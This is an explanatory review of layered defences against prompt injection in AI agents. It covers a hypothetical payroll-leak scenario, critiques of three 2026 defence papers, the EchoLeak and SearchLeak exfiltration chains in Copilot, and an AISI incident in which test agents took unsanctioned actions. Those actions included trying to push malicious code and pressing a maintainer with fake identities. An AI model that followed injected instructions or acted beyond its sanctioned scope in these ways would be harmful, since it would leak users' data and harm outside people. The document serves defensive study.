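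4. In April, Ana returns to the same conversation and asks the assistant to send the provider a payroll report. It loads the note and emails the report to the attacker. Ana's access token is valid, so the payroll service has no reason to object. A check before sending would find that the address isn't in the company's contacts and that Ana never approved this message.
5. Ana notices the mistake and presses undo. The harness restores her files and conversation, but it can't recall the email. The note also stays in memory, and the inference server keeps its old KV cache. A week later, Ben asks the assistant to send payroll his hours and bank details, and they go to the attacker too. A rollback record that listed the versions of the files, conversation, memory and cache would show that the last two had not changed back.

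The check in step 4 would have prevented both leaks. The company still needs the earlier records, because blocking an email doesn't remove the false note, and the assistant could read the address out to Ana the next day. With the records, an administrator can trace the blocked email to the note and the note to the web page, then delete everything else that came from that page. Researchers have measured many of these failures separately, but Shah and Kathrotia note that no single benchmark yet covers the whole chain.

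### Recording every transfer

Their November 2026 study tests whether better records would catch such failures. It tracks eight kinds of transfer, in which a harness moves or changes information: reading a tool result, assembling the prompt, compacting the history, writing a memory, merging memories, taking an action, rolling back and delegating to a sub-agent. At each transfer, code outside the model records the input, the output, the labels on both and any approval. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so later tampering is detectable.

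Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 multi-step agent trajectories. Half were normal, and half contained a planted fault, such as a dropped rule, a replayed approval or an incomplete rollback.

| Records available | Faults detected | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard activity traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All transfers, deterministic checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
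| All transfers, full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Tool logs did badly because many of these faults occur between tool calls. The deterministic checks missed only rules that a summary had lost through paraphrasing, and recognising those requires a model. The links between each piece of text and its sources were especially useful. Without them, the system identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of cases.

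The researchers chose and planted the faults themselves, and their system records exactly the information needed to find them. The 98.3% result shows that the design works as intended, but it is little evidence of how many unexpected failures the system would catch in a real company. With zero false alarms in 120 normal runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

The comparison with tool logs is still useful, because a log can't show that a rule was dropped if it never recorded the rule. The overhead is also low. Most deterministic checks took 12 to 22 microseconds, and 1,000 records take up about half a megabyte, not counting the full text they refer to. That text may include salaries, so the audit store needs its own access controls and deletion policy.

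### The order of layers

Permission filters and provenance labels should come before any step that rewrites text, because a summary can spread a secret or erase its source. The harness should also copy Ana's standing rules from her messages before outside text enters the context, so that a web page can't influence which rules the harness saves. Copying the rules takes an extra model call, and the model may miss a rule. Strict labels will also block some legitimate work when a record is incomplete.

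Injection filters should run after the harness unpacks a document and before it encodes or shortens the text. This slows responses and causes more false alarms on long documents.

The last check should happen immediately before the tool runs, because permissions and approvals can change while the assistant is working. Code should make this check first. A model-based judge can then look for problems that the rules don't cover. The judge can block an action but can't approve one that the code has rejected. Using both takes advantage of the low overlap that Yang found between patterns and judges, but someone has to write the rules and extend them whenever the company adds a tool.

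Permissions, approvals and the number of times each approval has been used should be kept outside the prompt, in a store that the agent can't edit and a rollback can't reverse. If that store goes offline, payments have to wait. Errors in the store are also serious. When Xu and colleagues deliberately marked tools that change data as read-only, 97% of their security tests ended in an unsafe action.

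A check outside the prompt can also leave the assistant stuck if it blocks a call without giving a reason. On 100 tasks under attack, agents safely finished only 9 when they got no explanation. Structured feedback raised that to 37, and prompting them to replan around the reason for the refusal raised it to 55. The explanation should come from a fixed list written by the company, since an error message that quotes the blocked email would put the attacker's text back into the model's context.

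## Tests and failures of complete stacks

Three papers from 2026 describe complete stacks of defences and support them with very different kinds of evidence. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues put three layers around a customer-support chatbot that searches a collection of documents. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao add digital signatures to an agent's instructions and history. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti describes the defences for nine agents at a healthcare technology company.

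| | Ahmed and colleagues | Rajagopalan and Rao | Maiti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Input filter, source tags with a document scanner, output check | Pattern filter, checks at each tool, signed instructions, tamper-evident history, comparison with the user's request | Sandbox, credential proxy, outbound allow-list, prompt rules |
| Threats | Injection by users and through documents | Six categories, including injection, poisoned history and replayed requests | Six areas, including stolen credentials, data theft and injection |
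| Attack trials | 284 attacks on each of three models | One example per category, number of trials not given | None |
| Attack success | 71.4% with no layers, 11.3% with all three | 0% | Not measured |
| Layers removed | Every combination | No | No |
| Normal use | 4.8% of harmless queries blocked, 61 milliseconds of delay | No false alarms, 1.8% overhead | A few milliseconds per connection, task success not measured |
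| Adaptive attackers | No | None reported | No |

### Three layers around a chatbot

The first layer in Ahmed and colleagues' stack compares the user's message with known attack phrases, then runs a trained classifier. The second labels each part of the prompt with its source, adds instructions on which sources take priority, and scans retrieved documents for obvious injections. The third checks the reply for a leaked system prompt, harmful content or a change of persona.

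The results are averages over GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

| Layers switched on | Attack success | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source tags | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input and source tags | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Source tags and output | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

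Removing any one layer from the full stack raises attack success from 11.3% to between 22.4% and 31.5%, so every layer contributes. If each layer stopped the same share of attacks in the stack as it did alone, about 17.3% would succeed. The measured rate is probably lower because the layers check different text. For example, the document scanner checks poisoned documents, which never pass through the input filter.

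The paper also wrongly claims that the layers' combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Alone, the layers cut attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which add up to 79.6 points. The combined cut cannot exceed 71.4 points, because only 71.4% of attacks succeeded without the layers.

Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. The full stack should block every harmless query that the input filter blocks alone, yet its false alarm rate is lower. The difference is less than one query in 224, so it could be a small error. The paper attributes the low rate to the second layer removing injections before they reach the third, but harmless queries contain no injections. The listed sources of attacks also add up to 2,240, while the dataset contains 2,840.

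A bigger concern is that at least half of the attacks are GPT-4o paraphrases of the others. Ahmed and colleagues don't mention keeping each attack and its paraphrases on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they didn't, the classifier was trained on close copies of the test attacks. This would also make the stack look better than it should in the comparison with NeMo Guardrails, an open-source system that let through 35.1% of attacks on its default settings.

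The attacks were fixed single messages, but adaptive attacks have broken most individual defences of these kinds. Of the 32 successful attacks in the paper's error analysis, 12 used new phrasing that the input filter missed and 8 were soft suggestions inside documents. An attacker who could adapt would presumably use more of both. Two of the five authors list affiliations with an AI company, though this matters less than the limits of the test set. The study is fair evidence that filters at different points catch different attacks, but it does little to show that a determined attacker would fail 89% of the time.

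Ana's company would also have to change the second layer, which ranks retrieved documents above the user. That ranking makes some sense for a public chatbot, where the user may be the attacker, but in an office assistant that retrieves email, it would put a stranger's message above Ana's.

### Signed instructions and a 100% score

An agent often turns one request into a series of smaller instructions. Rajagopalan and Rao's system signs each of them and attaches both the instruction it came from and the user's original request. A new instruction can't have more permissions than its parent:

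$$P_{child} = P_{parent} \cap P_{tool} \cap P_{org}$$

The three sets on the right are the permissions of the parent instruction, the tool and the organisation. The system also links the entries in the agent's history with hashes, as Shah and Kathrotia's audit records do, so that later tampering can be detected.

The permission rule guarantees that no sequence of instructions can add a permission that the user's request lacked, whatever the model does.

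The 100% detection rate is much weaker evidence. The paper shows one example attack for each of six categories and leaves the full evaluation for a later version. It doesn't give the number of attacks or harmless requests. If there were only six attacks, a stack that misses 39% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six. Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security, also makes the platform the system runs on.

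As with signed memories, the signature on an instruction doesn't show who supplied the idea for it. The agent signs all its own instructions, including any it wrote because of a stranger's email, and the hash chain records that email as a genuine tool result. This design relies mostly on the policy to stop the resulting request.

In the paper's main example, a document tells the agent to search for a file of credentials, and four layers each block the search. Rajagopalan and Rao call these layers "multiplicative barriers", but three of them rely on the same policy entry, which bans names containing "credential". Without that entry, all three would let the request through. The fourth checks signatures, which would be valid if the agent had produced the instruction itself.

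A ban like that wouldn't help Ana, who is allowed to send salaries to the pension provider. Only the fifth layer, a language model that compares each operation with the original request, might detect that she never asked for all the salaries. That layer is optional and advisory. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their design can't prevent misuse of legitimate permissions, and call policy writing its biggest limitation.

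### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti's design relies less on written instructions. Each agent runs in gVisor, a sandbox that intercepts its requests to the operating system's kernel. A separate program, the credential proxy, holds the agent's keys and attaches them to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees them. Network rules allow each agent to contact only listed destinations. The fourth layer labels untrusted text and gives the model written rules about it. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle because it depends on the model following instructions.

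The first three layers are deterministic and would limit the damage even if the model obeyed an attacker, but the paper doesn't report any attacks on them. Its security evidence consists of an audit and a table that matches the design to 11 case studies from other researchers' two-week test of similar agents. In one of those cases, an agent disclosed 124 email records to someone who had no right to them.

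The abstract claims that the design covers all 11 cases, and a later section claims that it directly mitigates nine. The table supports eight. Of the other three, one is only partly covered, one is outside the design's scope, and one, in which agents helped each other, needed no defence.

It is also unclear how much of the stack was running. The abstract describes the architecture as deployed, but a later section calls the full version a "migration target". The three completed stages mostly added firewalls, tighter file permissions and network logging to ordinary virtual machines. The paper describes a 90-day deployment, but its dated steps, from the first machine image to the audit, span 36 days.

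The audit itself is more convincing because it found specific mistakes. One machine had 12 sets of credentials in a file that loads whenever someone opens a command line. On two machines, any local program could read the agent's main configuration file, which held its credentials. The company fixed all four serious problems the day it found them. The credential proxy would prevent this kind of mistake, though a hijacked agent could still use the proxy to make authenticated requests.

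The outbound allow-list has a similar gap. Some agents are allowed to contact GitHub, Slack or Telegram, where attackers can also have accounts. A rule that checks only the destination doesn't block data sent to an attacker's account on one of these services.

Tony, the AI agent that conducted the audit, can log in to all nine machines. Maiti recognises that this access makes Tony the most valuable target in the fleet. An ordinary scanning program could look for exposed keys and wrong file permissions without being vulnerable to prompt injection.

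Maiti is an executive at Commure, a healthcare technology company, and runs another technology company, so Maiti stands to benefit from a favourable account. The paper is useful as a design and as a record of ordinary mistakes in a working fleet of agents. It can't show how often the stack would stop an attack, or how much work the agents would still get done with it in place.

### EchoLeak, one control at a time

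Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an email from a stranger could make Copilot leak this material. The leak could happen when an employee asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak.

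Microsoft's advisory, in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), rates the severity of EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025 and published the advisory on 11 June. Ravia (2025) gives the most direct account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the flaw from public information and did not reproduce it.

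Copilot had several layers of defence, and the attack met them in roughly this order.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Email security | The message was plain text with no malware to find |
| Injection classifier | It missed the instructions, which read like a note to a colleague |
| User permissions | They worked, but the employee was allowed to open sensitive files |
| Isolation of outside text | Absent, so the email and internal files entered the same prompt |
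| Limits on tools | Copilot couldn't send email, but it could write a web address into its reply |
| Link filter | It removed the usual form of outside link and missed a less common one |
| Image allow-list | It blocked the attacker's site but allowed a Microsoft service that fetches outside addresses for its callers |
| Source references | The injected text told Copilot not to mention the email |
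| User approval | Nobody asked, because browsers load images automatically |

The attack sent the stolen information out in the address of an image. The browser requested the image from the permitted Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker's server. The service was another confused deputy because it used its place on the allow-list to carry out an outsider's request. A check on tool calls would not have caught this, because displaying the reply sent the data.

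EchoLeak also shows that multiplying miss rates can overstate protection even when layers fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 1,000 attempts on average, but one who can defeat the layers separately needs about 30. Aim Labs defeated them separately. According to Ravia, the team got past the classifier first and the link filter second, then searched the image allow-list for a service that would forward requests.

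Several changes could have stopped the attack without a better classifier. Copilot could have kept outside email out of any prompt that contained internal files, though this would have worsened its answers to questions that need both. A less disruptive change would have been to stop automatically loading images from addresses the model wrote. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta, and the second change would have removed one of the trifecta's three parts.

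Reddy and Gujral list which defences should work against each step. They expect tight outbound controls to stop the automatic leak, but say source tags and checks on the format of replies would not stop it by themselves. This is plausible, but a note beside the list refers to "our tests", although they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that they ran no experiments.

Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Customers therefore depended on Microsoft to change the product. Aim Labs had developed guardrails against such attacks, which gave it a reason to stress how new the threat was. But Microsoft's own severity score supports the claim that the flaw was serious.

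### Copilot in 2026

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found a related chain of flaws in Copilot's enterprise search and called it SearchLeak. This attack required the victim to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot then treated part of the web address as a request. TechRadar lists the other two flaws as a timing error in how the page displayed the reply and a way around the allow-list through Microsoft's Bing search engine. The Next Web points out that ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag a Microsoft address.

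Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5, and reports that nobody had exploited it before the fix. Both this attack and EchoLeak got data out through a trusted Microsoft service that could fetch an outside address. Fixing one such service leaves others on the list of permitted destinations, so a company should check what an outsider could make each one do.

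Another Copilot failure in 2026 involved no attacker. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that a "code issue" let Copilot use labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft's notice is dated 3 February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected.

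The labels were correct and the policy was in force, but the software didn't apply it to two folders. The users could already read their own sent mail, so this is less serious than a leak to a stranger. Still, sent mail is where Ana's payroll totals would be. A company could catch this kind of error by putting a labelled test message in every folder and regularly asking the assistant about each one.

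### A sandbox that held

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the capabilities of new models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a security challenge. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

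No agent broke out of the sandbox, which was meant to protect AISI's other systems. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure rather than a containment failure. The agents were allowed to use the internet, but nobody intended them to use it this way.

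Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, but this isn't a general rate of misbehaviour. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used instructions that an earlier agent had left online. Some task descriptions were also faulty and led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI is still investigating how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

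The first action took place on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI now plans monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and finer controls on network access. A list of permitted sites would have the same gap as Maiti's, because an agent that can download from GitHub may also be able to post there.

### Where the evidence disagrees

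Filters performed well in Ahmed and colleagues' chatbot study, where the output check was the best single layer, but Aim Labs got past both the input and output filters in Copilot. One reason for the difference is that Aim Labs could adapt its attack. Another is that the chatbot study measured different harms. Its output check looks for problems such as a leaked system prompt or harmful content, so it could pass an accurate answer about a project even if that answer contained a strange image address.

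The two tests that used attacks also leave out failures that involve no attacker. Maiti's company left keys in readable files, Microsoft's software skipped two folders, and AISI gave its agents wider access than the task needed. Fixing any of these might not change a benchmark score.

Incidents don't reveal how often a stack works, because researchers publish the attacks that got through, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many others Copilot stopped. The lack of known victims also doesn't prove that there were none. Reddy and Gujral note that a successful EchoLeak attack would have looked like a broken image to the employee.

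EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the AISI incident all involved a permitted route to the outside that could do more than its designers intended. Neither the chatbot study nor the signed-instruction paper tested such routes. A company can test its own routes by planting a fake salary record and replacing the model with a simple script that tries to send the record out by every available means, including links and images in replies. The result then doesn't depend on whether the testers thought of the right wording to trick a model.
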